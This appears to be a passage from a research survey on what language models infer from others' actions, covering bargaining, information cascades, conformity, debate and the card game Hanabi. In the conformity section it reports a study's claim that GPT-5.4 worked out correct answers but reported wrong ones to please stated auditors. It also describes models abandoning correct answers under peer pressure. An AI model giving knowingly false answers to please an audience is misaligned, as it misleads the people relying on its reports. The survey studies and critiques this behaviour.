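A buyer can learn about an item's value from the owner's response to an offer, since a rejection can mean the item is worth more than expected and an acceptance that it is worth less. Cohen and Li discuss an experiment in which a company is worth between $1.50 and $6 to its owner, who alone knows the exact figure, and 50% more to the buyer. If the owner accepts an offer of $3, the company is worth between $1.50 and $3 to the owner, or about $3.38 on average to the buyer. If the owner rejects it, the company is worth between $3 and $6 to the owner.

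A cursed buyer expects the company to be worth about $5.63 to it whether or not the owner accepts. It offers $3.56 and expects to gain about $2.06 if the owner accepts, but would gain only about 23 cents on average. The best offer is $3. People in the experiment bid even more than a cursed buyer would.

The buyer in this experiment makes only one offer. If it could make another, an owner might reject a good offer hoping for a better one, and the rejection would be weaker evidence of the company's value.

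Several studies from 2026 let language models bargain over many rounds, but there is little evidence on what they learn from rejection. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. A buyer and a seller named prices at the same time in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range.

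The uninformed side did better. With Opus 4.7, an uninformed buyer got 69% of the available gain and an uninformed seller got 64%. With GPT-5.5, the shares were 59% and 67%. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with a price beyond it about two-thirds of the time, which unintentionally made them tough bargainers. Agents that knew the limit opened more gently and conceded more. This looks like a belief-action gap, since the prompt gave the informed agents the correct limit and they failed to exploit it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents accurately described the other side's preferences when the prompt supplied them, but did not reliably get better deals as a result.

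The uninformed agents in the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues also made concessions after failed rounds. But they had started further from a deal, so the concessions could have come from an ordinary habit of moving towards the other side. When the researchers removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 agents see only each other's offers, the uninformed side still did better. This shows that the opening prices mattered, but not that the agents learned the other side's limit from the offers.

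Opening offers can reveal a lot to an attentive agent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, buyers with high demand opened by asking for an average of 78 units, and those with low demand asked for 42. Sellers who had to open without this information proposed about 60 units, the average for all buyers, instead of a menu of contracts designed to make buyers reveal their demand. Bargaining took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The extra rounds gave the sellers more evidence, but it is unclear how much they used it.

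The most suitable design for answering this question is in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*. They had 13 models bargain with a simulated partner whose rules the researchers knew exactly, and asked the models for their beliefs about its price limit, urgency and bargaining style. They then compared three conditions:

- The agent infers these facts from the partner's prices and messages.
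- The prompt gives the agent the correct posterior.
- The prompt gives the agent the facts themselves.

If an agent does better when given the posterior, the improvement measures how much it loses through poor inference. If an agent still does badly when it knows the facts, the problem is in how it acts on them. The leading models closed nearly all the deals they could, but differed in how much they gained and how accurate their beliefs were.

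As in poker, a reasonable agent could lose marks by assuming a different strategy for its partner. The comparison also covers whole negotiations, so it combines what the agent learns from rejections with what it learns from messages and counteroffers. Asking for the agent's belief immediately before and after a rejection that comes without a message or counteroffer would isolate what it learns from the rejection, and the simulator's rules would determine how large the change should be.

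## When models follow earlier choices too closely

An agent can learn too little from others' moves by ignoring what they reveal, as a player in cursed equilibrium does. It can also infer too much from them by treating every earlier choice as new evidence, even when some people were only following those before them.

### How a cascade starts

Economists described this problem in two papers from 1992, one by Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In a simple version, people choose one after another between options A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person gets a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. They can see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

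1. The first person follows their signal and chooses A. Everyone else can infer that the signal was A, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A.
2. The second person also chooses A. A signal for B would have balanced the evidence and led them to choose B, so their signal must have been A too. The odds are now 4 to 1, or 80%.
3. The third person chooses A whatever their signal, because a signal for B would only cut the odds to 2 to 1. Their choice therefore tells the others nothing.
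4. The fourth person has a signal for B. The correct odds are 4 to 1, halved to 2 to 1, so they should put A at 67%. If they count all three choices as separate signals, they start from 8 to 1 and put A at 80%.

Everyone after the second person chooses A, which economists call an information cascade. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, give the general condition. If signals are right with probability q, and the earlier choices put the probability of A at b, the next choice reveals that person's signal only when

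1 − q ≤ b ≤ q

In the example, b reaches 80% after two choices, which is above 67%.

The fourth person is right to choose A whichever signal they get, but anyone who counts every earlier choice as separate evidence will be too sure of A, and increasingly so as the line grows. After ten choices of A, someone with a signal for B should still put A at 67%, but someone who counts every choice would put it at 99.8%. This overconfidence matters when a later person has better evidence. If the eleventh person's signal for B is right 90% of the time, the chance of A is only 31% and they should choose B. If they counted all ten earlier choices, they would still choose A.

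A group can end up wrong even if everyone in it reasons correctly. Each person's own signal is wrong a third of the time, so the first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the next two start afresh. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong option, compared with one in three for a person deciding alone. But if 101 people each followed their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

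Observers often can't tell which choices are redundant. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that reports do not generally reveal whether they share a source, and cites experiments in which people double-counted information from a common source.

### Advisers' choices against private evidence

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models on decisions like these, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical version, the model saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians. The symptom and each clinician were right two-thirds of the time, as in the example above. The legal and investment versions used accuracies of 55% and 70%.

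The study then estimated how much weight the models gave each kind of evidence. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a lower weight means the models updated too little on that evidence. The last two columns below are for a model whose private evidence contradicts two advisers who agree with each other. They give the correct probability that the advisers are right and the probability implied by the estimated weights (calculated from the published figures).

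| Decision | Weight on private evidence | Weight on advisers' choices | Correct probability | Implied probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 0.57 | 0.66 | 67% | 63% |
| Legal | 0.81 | 1.55 | 55% | 61% |
| Investment | 0.85 | 0.71 | 70% | 62% |

The models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where all the evidence was weak. The study interprets this as a shift towards conformity for its own sake under high uncertainty. But the implied probability is close to 62% in all three tasks, so a simpler explanation is that the models didn't adjust enough for how accurate the evidence was. The tasks also differed in subject and wording, so it is hard to attribute the result to uncertainty alone. The excess was small. When the evidence favored one legal outcome, the models' average confidence in it was at most about 3 percentage points too high.

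Whether the prompt described an adviser as a human or an AI made almost no difference. But the analysis weights every adviser's choice equally, so it can't show whether models give less weight to a choice that may only repeat earlier ones.

Arghal and colleagues had language model agents read a message about a car and decide whether to buy it. The agents changed their beliefs too little when the message agreed with what they already believed and too much when it disagreed. This tendency should delay cascades, because an agent that has it needs a stronger public belief before it abandons its own signal.

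### Song recommendations by 168,480 agents

Small errors by individual agents can add up when each agent's choice becomes evidence for the next. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song.

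The new version used 48 newly generated songs and 13 models released between 2024 and 2026. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds":

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw the current counts beside the titles, in random order.
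- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the titles also appeared in order of popularity.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved from their shares in the world without counts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all the songs:

share with counts × log (share with counts / share without counts)

The divergence is zero if the counts make no difference. If two songs had equal shares without counts but 90% and 10% with them, it would be about 0.37.

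Seeing the counts changed every model's results. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did when the titles were in random order, and about four times as far when the titles were ordered by popularity. Models that did not write out reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with random ordering and 3.2 times as far with popularity ordering. When titles were ordered by popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

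Early choices also had a lasting effect. The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world and with its share in the world without counts. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Random order: first 30 | Random order: no-count world | Popularity order: first 30 | Popularity order: no-count world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
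| Humans | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

When the list was sorted by popularity, Gemma's later agents reproduced almost exactly whatever the first 30 happened to like. GPT-5's high figures are weaker evidence of copying, because its agents' choices also stayed close to what they would have chosen without counts. Agents with the same tastes will resemble the first 30 even if they ignore the counts.

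People's choices tended to move closer to the independent ranking over time. When Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half, the later choices were closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the change went in different directions, and it averaged about zero when titles were in order of popularity. These results don't rule out a correction after more than 720 agents.

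The comparison with humans is only rough. The people listened to the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, while the agents read lyrics, always picked four and made recommendations. Unlike most models, people also favored songs near the top of a list even when the order was random. In the worlds where songs were sorted by popularity, some of the human herding may therefore have come from the songs' positions in the list. Hashemi and colleagues think they may have understated how much more the models responded to popularity itself as a result.

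It is also hard to say how much of the herding was a mistake by individual agents. No choice of song is correct, and a recommendation count is some evidence of what listeners like. The prompt did not say that earlier agents had seen the counts too, so an agent could not know how many recommendations were redundant. The limit of four songs added to the herding, because agents could recommend only songs they had picked. When agents could pick 12 songs, the average divergence in the popularity-ordered worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

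More capable models diverged less. A model's divergence correlated with its score on a general capability index at −0.85 when titles were listed by popularity and at −0.55 when they were in random order, though the second correlation was just short of statistical significance. The most capable model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably herd less on this task. But even the reasoning models in the study did not reliably correct themselves.

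### A stated consensus that is wrong

Following others is more clearly a mistake when the agent already has enough evidence to find the answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put people in this situation by asking them to match the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer. They went along with the group in about 32% of those trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

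In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model had to find an ID by connecting three facts scattered through computer logs. Every prompt suggested a wrong ID at the start. Some prompts also named auditors who would check the model's work. If there were two or more auditors, the prompt said they had unanimously agreed on the wrong ID. No auditors took part.

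The table shows how often each model found the right ID when the surrounding text came from software bug reports.

| Model | No auditors | One auditor, no stated answer | Two who agree | Five who agree | Adopted the wrong ID (two auditors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% | 74% |

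The models almost never adopted the wrong ID when the prompt merely suggested it, so the stated consensus evidently made a difference. But it is hard to tell whether the auditors' authority influenced the models or just another mention of the wrong ID. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an assertion can influence models as much as attributing it to several speakers. A stricter control would repeat the wrong ID without mentioning any auditors.

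Five auditors usually did less harm than two, so the models don't seem to have counted each auditor as a vote. But the auditors' identities changed along with their number, so the two conditions are not strictly comparable. Conformity also doesn't explain every failure. With text from everyday conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned one auditor who had endorsed nothing, and it adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those trials.

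Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then reported the wrong one to please the auditors. With five auditors and the bug reports, its responses scored 0.71 for citing the relevant facts, but only 37% of its answers were right. The score is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because a response that cites no facts still gets 0.2, and a model can cite facts without connecting them correctly.

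More recent models still follow others, but mainly when the others' answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model first filled a blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it used. The models then chose between pairs of words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often.

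With ten other participants, models chose the group's word more often if they had often used it themselves, by an average of 49 percentage points. The average increase was 30 points for a new word close in meaning to the model's favorite, and there was no average increase for a new word far from it in meaning. For words the models had often used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

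Several words can fit a sentence, so it is reasonable to let other people's answers break a near-tie. There is no correct posterior to compare with, so the results can't show whether the models moved too far. The increases changed little between five and ten participants. The models may have treated the extra agreement as redundant, or many may have already switched.

On factual questions, a change from a right answer to a wrong one is easier to identify. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on three sets of questions. A single wrong peer led them to abandon 11% to 43% of their correct answers, depending on the question set, and more wrong peers led them to abandon more. When a whole group was wrong, models that abandoned an answer adopted the group's answer 84% to 89% of the time, so they were not just losing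 confidence in their own answers.

Making a model less likely to change its answer does not solve the problem, because peers are sometimes right. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the same study found that remedies generally made models less receptive to correct peers as well as wrong ones. On one set of questions, reasoning helped models both accept correct peers and resist wrong ones, but the trade-off remained on the other two sets. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to detect whether the first answer was right.

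### Debate between models

Agents in a debate give reasons for their answers, but these don't always help other agents tell good answers from bad ones. In 2023, *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* found that conformity among ChatGPT agents generally increased from one round to the next, and that this conformity improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three agents answer questions, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers twice. The groups combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten ways. Wynn and colleagues compared a majority vote before the debate with one after it:

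- On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating.
- On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, seven did worse. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents.
- On school mathematics problems, six did better.

Many of the changes were only a point or two, which could be chance. Debate may help more in mathematics because an agent can check each step of another agent's argument, although Wynn and colleagues did not test this explanation.

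Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Some of this is expected, since the agents were mostly right at the start and had more right answers to lose. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling them they would score a point for each correct answer did not help.

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it looks, even if none of them copies another. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their answers are not independent. Agents may also have read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge who could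 see the original material.

### Ignoring a move while copying it

One model can make both errors because another player's choice, like the failed moves in Gumaan's experiments, is both evidence to interpret and text to copy. A model may copy the text without interpreting the evidence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a related explanation, that agents take in only part of what they see and rely on the most prominent sources. An answer that several others have given is easier to notice than the conditions under which they gave it.

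If three people choose A and the agent then chooses A, it may have reasoned correctly or just copied them. To tell which, researchers could keep the three choices the same and change only what the prompt says about how people made them. Suppose the agent's own signal favors B and is right two times in three. Based on that signal alone, A has a 33% chance of being correct.

| How the three people chose A | Correct probability of A |
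| --- | --- |
| Each followed a signal that is right two times in three, without seeing the others' choices | 80% |
| They had the same kind of signal, but each saw the earlier choices and reasoned correctly | 67% |
| Each tossed a coin | 6% if the coin is known to favor the wrong option two times in three, 33% if it is fair |

An agent that took every choice at face value would answer 80% in all of these cases, and one that ignored the choices would answer 33%. The fair coin gives the clearest measure of copying because those choices carry no information, so any answer above 33% must come from something other than evidence. With the biased coin, a choice of A is evidence for B, so copying favors A while correct inference favors B. A model that copied the choices without considering what they implied would give about the same answer every time, somewhere above 33%.

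The experiment would also need one version that mentions A just as often without saying that anyone chose it, and another that swaps the labels A and B. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) has a similar design. It compares models' answers with exact posteriors at four levels of dependence between pieces of evidence.

Researchers would have to ask the agent for probabilities, because A is the better choice at both 80% and 67%. They could test choices instead by giving the agent a stronger signal for B, one that is right 85% of the time. The correct probability of A would then be 59% if the three people had chosen separately and 41% if they had seen each other's choices, so the agent should choose A in the first case and B in the second.

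## Hints and plays in the card game Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the players share one score and often choose a move to inform a partner. Poker players and bidders, by contrast, reveal information as a side effect of trying to win.

Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. The 50 cards come in five colors, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each color from 1 up to 5 and gets a point for each card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

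- Play a card. If it isn't the next card in its color's stack, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint.
- Spend a hint by naming a color or a number and pointing to every matching card in one teammate's hand.

The team starts with eight hints and can never hold more than that, so players can't fully describe each other's cards. The game ends when the team loses its third life. The team then scores zero under the standard rules, but some studies let it keep its points.

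### What a red hint means

Suppose two people are playing and the red stack has reached 1. One player points to one of her partner's five cards and says "red". He learns that this card is red and that his other four cards are not. He can also consider why she chose to use a hint on that card now. The rules guarantee that the color information is true, but anything he infers from her choice is less certain.

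If her partner holds no red cards and nobody has discarded one, nine red cards are still unseen, and two of them are 2s. Judging by the colors alone, the chance that she can play the card is 2/9, or 22%. But suppose her partner would give this hint 70% of the time if the card were playable and 5% of the time if it weren't. Then

odds that the card is playable = (2/7) × (0.70/0.05) = 4 to 1, or 80%

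At 22%, playing the card would probably cost a life. At 80%, it is usually worth the risk.

Partners can make hints more informative by agreeing on conventions that give a hint meaning beyond its literal content. Under one common convention, players hint only at cards that their partner will eventually play. A convention like this works only if both partners follow it.

### How much people read into hints

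In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people gain from hints beyond their literal content. Using 425 two-player games from the online platform hanab.live, they calculated how often each play would fail if the player knew only what the hints literally said and which cards were visible, then compared this with how often the plays actually failed. They did the same for people who played with one of three rule-based programs.

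| The person's partner | Failures expected from literal content | Actual failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 31% | 5% |
| Full | 39% | 14% |
| Intentional | 38% | 18% |
| Outer | 41% | 34% |

When people played with each other, the card with the lowest calculated risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose on the same turns. So they were not simply choosing by that calculation.

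Full and Intentional choose each hint by the action they want the person to take, while Outer gives information the person lacks. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other programs' hints, but people failed most often with Outer. One reason is that Outer's hints pointed to playable cards less often (44% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for the other two).

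Reading too much into a partner's hints can also lead to failed plays. When people played together, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22% of the time, far below the 69% expected. When people played with the programs, such cards failed 84% of the time, more than the 72% expected. The people may have inferred a meaning that wasn't in the program's hints.

A gap between expected and actual failures doesn't prove that players work out their partners' reasons. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a player that always played the card its partner had just hinted at. With a partner that hinted at playable cards, this player failed 15.5 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. The human pairs are also unusual, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches its own conventions.

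People seem to be especially good at understanding indirect hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examined turns when a partner had just given a color hint about one card and the player played a different one. People failed 61 points less often than expected on these plays, compared with 14 points for the most advanced trained program in the comparison. These plays made up under 3% of the human total, though.

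### Programs built for Hanabi

In 2020, researchers proposed Hanabi as a challenge for AI because players must communicate through their actions. The best rule-based programs from 2017 averaged about 17 points with two players. Programs trained by playing with copies of themselves have since reached about 24.

These high scores often depend on having a familiar partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several such programs. One kind scored 24.5 with itself, 15.6 with separately trained versions of itself, and 4.0 with a bot that follows the hanab.live conventions. Off-belief learning, a method from 2021, limits what a program may infer from past moves during training. Separately trained versions of this kind played almost perfectly together (23.8 points) but scored only 5.2 with the bot. Two programs can therefore both be excellent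 at Hanabi and still fail as a team because they interpret hints differently.

### Supplying the deductions

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, from January 2026, tested 17 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model played ten fixed deals with each team size from two to five, with separate copies of the same model in every seat. Teams kept their points if they lost all their lives. The agents played in up to three settings:

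- **Minimal state:** The prompt described the current position, including what hints had directly said about each card.
- **Ready-made deductions:** The prompt also listed every color and number that each card could still be, gave advice on strategy and asked the agent to calculate probabilities.
- **Own notes:** The agent had to work out what each player knew, write it down and update its notes on its next turn.

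Reasoning models generally scored above 13 even with the minimal prompt, while the other models scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 when given ready-made deductions. For example, Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. The best models' averages are near the lower quartile of scores from 80,699 games that people logged on BoardGameGeek. Experienced players score about 18 to 23.

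Almost all the models without extended reasoning did worse with the fuller prompt; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, lost about 4 points. The researchers found that these models followed simple instructions well but became confused when told to calculate probabilities, so those instructions may have done more harm than the deductions.

Only four models played with their own notes. Compared with ready-made deductions, their average scores fell by:

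- 1.2 points for o3
- 2.1 points for Grok-3-mini
- 3.7 points for o4-mini
- 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Errors in the notes probably explain much of this. A judge model scored the notes from five games against the correct deductions, giving Grok-3-mini 0.46 out of 1 and o4-mini 0.25, which matches the order of their losses. But the judge was also o4-mini, so these ratings may not be very reliable.

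One smaller experiment seems to show that giving an agent ready-made deductions can lower its score. Grok-3-mini played a single five-player deal ten times with a prompt from an earlier benchmark. When the researchers removed the list of what each card could be, its average score rose from 14.5 to 15.4. They concluded that the agents had not used the deductions effectively.

That is plausible, but the rise could easily be luck. If scores on this deal varied by about 2 points from run to run (an illustrative figure), two averages of ten runs would differ by at least 0.9 about a third of the time by chance. The highest score on this deal, 16.1, also came from a prompt that included the deductions and instructions to use them, but that prompt changed several other things, so the deductions may not be responsible for the score. The experiment suggests that the list made little difference to this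 model on this deal.

A similar table let small models solve almost every game of Clue. One reason for the difference is that deduction is enough to win Clue, but in Hanabi a list of possible cards omits the partner's reason for giving a hint. In the earlier example, the list would include red 2 but wouldn't raise its probability from 22% to 80%.

Even a fairly good score doesn't show that a model infers its partner's reasons. IGGI, a rule-based program from 2017, averages 17 points with two players although it plays only cards it can prove are safe. It chooses helpful hints but takes the hints it receives literally. A language model could score 15 to 18 the same way. Grok-3-mini consistently avoids losing lives, which would fit this style of play.

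When the researchers did encourage inference about intentions, the results were erratic. They built a team of specialized Grok-3-mini agents to advise on each move, including one that inferred teammates' intentions from their past moves. In two-player games, one run scored 23 and a few others scored below 10. The researchers blamed this agent's speculation and removed the agent from the two-player version.

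### Asking models to explain hints

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, measured inference about hints more directly. They ran five-player games with 14 models and collected three written statements about each hint:

- the giver's reason for the hint
- the receiver's interpretation of that reason
- the giver's prediction of how the receiver would interpret it

A judge model then rated how well the receiver's interpretation matched the giver's reason, and how well the giver's prediction matched the receiver's interpretation. Across the 14 models, interpretation ratings correlated with game scores at 0.76, and prediction ratings at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own hints.

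With only 14 models, it is too early to say that the correlation is stronger for interpretation than for prediction. The 95% intervals (calculated from the published correlations) overlap heavily, at about 0.38 to 0.92 for interpretation and 0.07 to 0.85 for prediction. The prediction rating also depends on the receiver, since a giver who expects a sensible interpretation gets a lower rating if the receiver misunderstands the hint.

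It is also unclear whether better interpretation caused the higher scores, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Llama 3.3 70B could apparently explain hints without playing well. Its ratings of 82% for interpretation and 70% for prediction were close to DeepSeek-R1's 87% and 68%, but it scored only 1.8 out of 25 in the game, compared with 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1 (both converted from a 100-point scale). A better test would be to check whether a single model's next play succeeds more often when it has understood the hint correctly.

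DeepSeek-R1 also scored far below the 13 or more it generally achieved in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. Scores from different scaffolds are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

### Poor inference or no shared convention

A low score could mean that agents infer too little from hints, or that they make reasonable inferences but assume different conventions.

Scores from mixed teams suggest that Grok-3-mini and o4-mini hardly used private conventions, though the two models may instead have had compatible ones. In the own-notes setting, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. If each model had relied heavily on its own conventions, the mixed teams would probably have scored lower than both kinds of unmixed team, as happens with many trained programs.

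Mismatched conventions cause failures in simpler games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly models from late 2025 on a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal.

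If Bob is equally likely to read the light correctly or incorrectly, signaling scores zero points on average, while showing him the animal guarantees 5. Signaling is better only if Bob has more than a 75% chance of reading the light correctly. Yet in one game Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Both described their choice as the natural one, although Gemini had also noted that there was no real reason to prefer its choice.

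Other failures come from poor reasoning about what a partner would learn, not from a mismatch. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy of itself, it began turning the light on for both animals. Bob can learn nothing from a light that is on for both, whatever convention the players use.

The same researchers also tried a small version of Hanabi, with three colors, three numbers and only one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions. In a typical failure, the receiver assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the giver was not following that convention. By contrast, agents that chose their own moves did as well as people in a guessing game where common sense was enough to interpret the hints. Mismatched conventions therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, but Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments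 don't separate a missing convention from weak reasoning about the partner.

Telling agents to avoid actions that rely on arbitrary conventions made them consistently choose the safe 5 points in Cat & Dog. But when agents played a similar game for ten rounds, the same instruction stopped them from developing a useful convention.

### Written conventions and the models of late 2026

The only published full-game results for models of late 2026 seem to come from programs that the models wrote. Chirra and colleagues gave each model up to two hours to write and test a program for two-player Hanabi. The program then played without further help from the model. In one condition, the model also received a written guide to the basic hanab.live conventions. The table shows average scores under the standard rules, where losing all three lives means a score of zero.

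| Model that wrote the program | With itself, no guide | With itself, guide | With the convention bot, no guide | With the convention bot, guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.7 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 14.9 | 20.3 |

The guide raised every program's score with the convention bot by 5 to 11 points. Claude Fable 5.1's program came close to 21.1, the bot's score when it plays with itself. This is strong evidence that a missing convention can account for most of the shortfall when a program scores low with an unfamiliar partner. The guide helped only with partners who used the same conventions. It slightly lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with bots trained on records of human games.

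The programs scored only about 19 to 22 when playing with copies of themselves, which a missing convention can't explain because both copies follow the same code. Chirra and colleagues suspect that beliefs that depend on a long history of moves are hard to code. The four models also knew the conventions better than they applied them. They earned 83% to 89% of the points on a test of what the conventions are, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples, such as interpreting a partner's hint.

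Some programs can also settle on a convention during play. In one of the kitchens that require this in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with themselves and 172 with programs it had written separately. Programs trained only with copies of themselves scored 145 and −81, respectively. Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by older models coordinated badly even in simple games, but those models had to write each program in one attempt, without testing it. The newer models and the chance to test programs probably both contributed to the improvement.

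These results show what a model can work out with two hours to prepare, not what it infers from a hint during a game. To study that inference, researchers could take the measure Fukushima and colleagues used on human players and apply it to the 1,520 language model games released with *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. If the models' plays failed about as often as the hints' literal content predicts, the models were probably inferring little from their partners' reasons for giving those hints. To find out why, researchers could repeat some deals with the conventions written into every agent's prompt. A large improvement would suggest that the agents had lacked a convention, and little change would suggest that they had trouble applying one.

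### Training on cooperative play

Training on Hanabi games can help a small model considerably. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing moves that o3 had rated highly, worked much better. The table shows the average scores on new deals.

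| Setting | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made deductions | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Own notes | 1.7 | 8.3 |

The trained model beat GPT-4.1 by about 4 points with ready-made deductions and came within about 3 points of o4-mini in both settings. It learned from 160 games. A conventional learning program played 64,000 games at each team size and never averaged more than 9 points, but it started from nothing, without the language model's earlier training.

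Part of the improvement may have come from understanding the rules. In one opening position, the original model wrote that it couldn't play any card because all the stacks were empty, when any 1 would have been safe. After imitation training, the model hinted at 1s early and then played them. This is much better play, but it requires little inference about a partner's reasons.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the number-guessing game Group Binary Search, played in groups of ten. The trained model won 73.0% of 200 games, compared with 61.0% for the original model. A repeat of the experiment gave similar results, 71.5% compared with 60.5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The trained model also improved at answering questions about the order of events in long texts, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the length of the text.

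It is less clear that the model became better at understanding other players. Groups of models tend to change their numbers too much in the group guessing game, so Hanabi training may have made the model steadier or better at keeping track of past rounds. Training another copy on a one-player game that requires as much memory would help separate these explanations. If that copy improved as much at group guessing, cooperation would not have been the important part of the training.

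Training can also combine a written convention with long self-play. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network to play Hanabi with itself and penalized it for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the guide. The network scored 24.3 with itself and 22.0 with the convention bot, which is higher than the bot scores with a copy of itself. It scored 21.8 with the bots trained on human games, about 4 points more than the program did.

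## The muddy children puzzle and common knowledge

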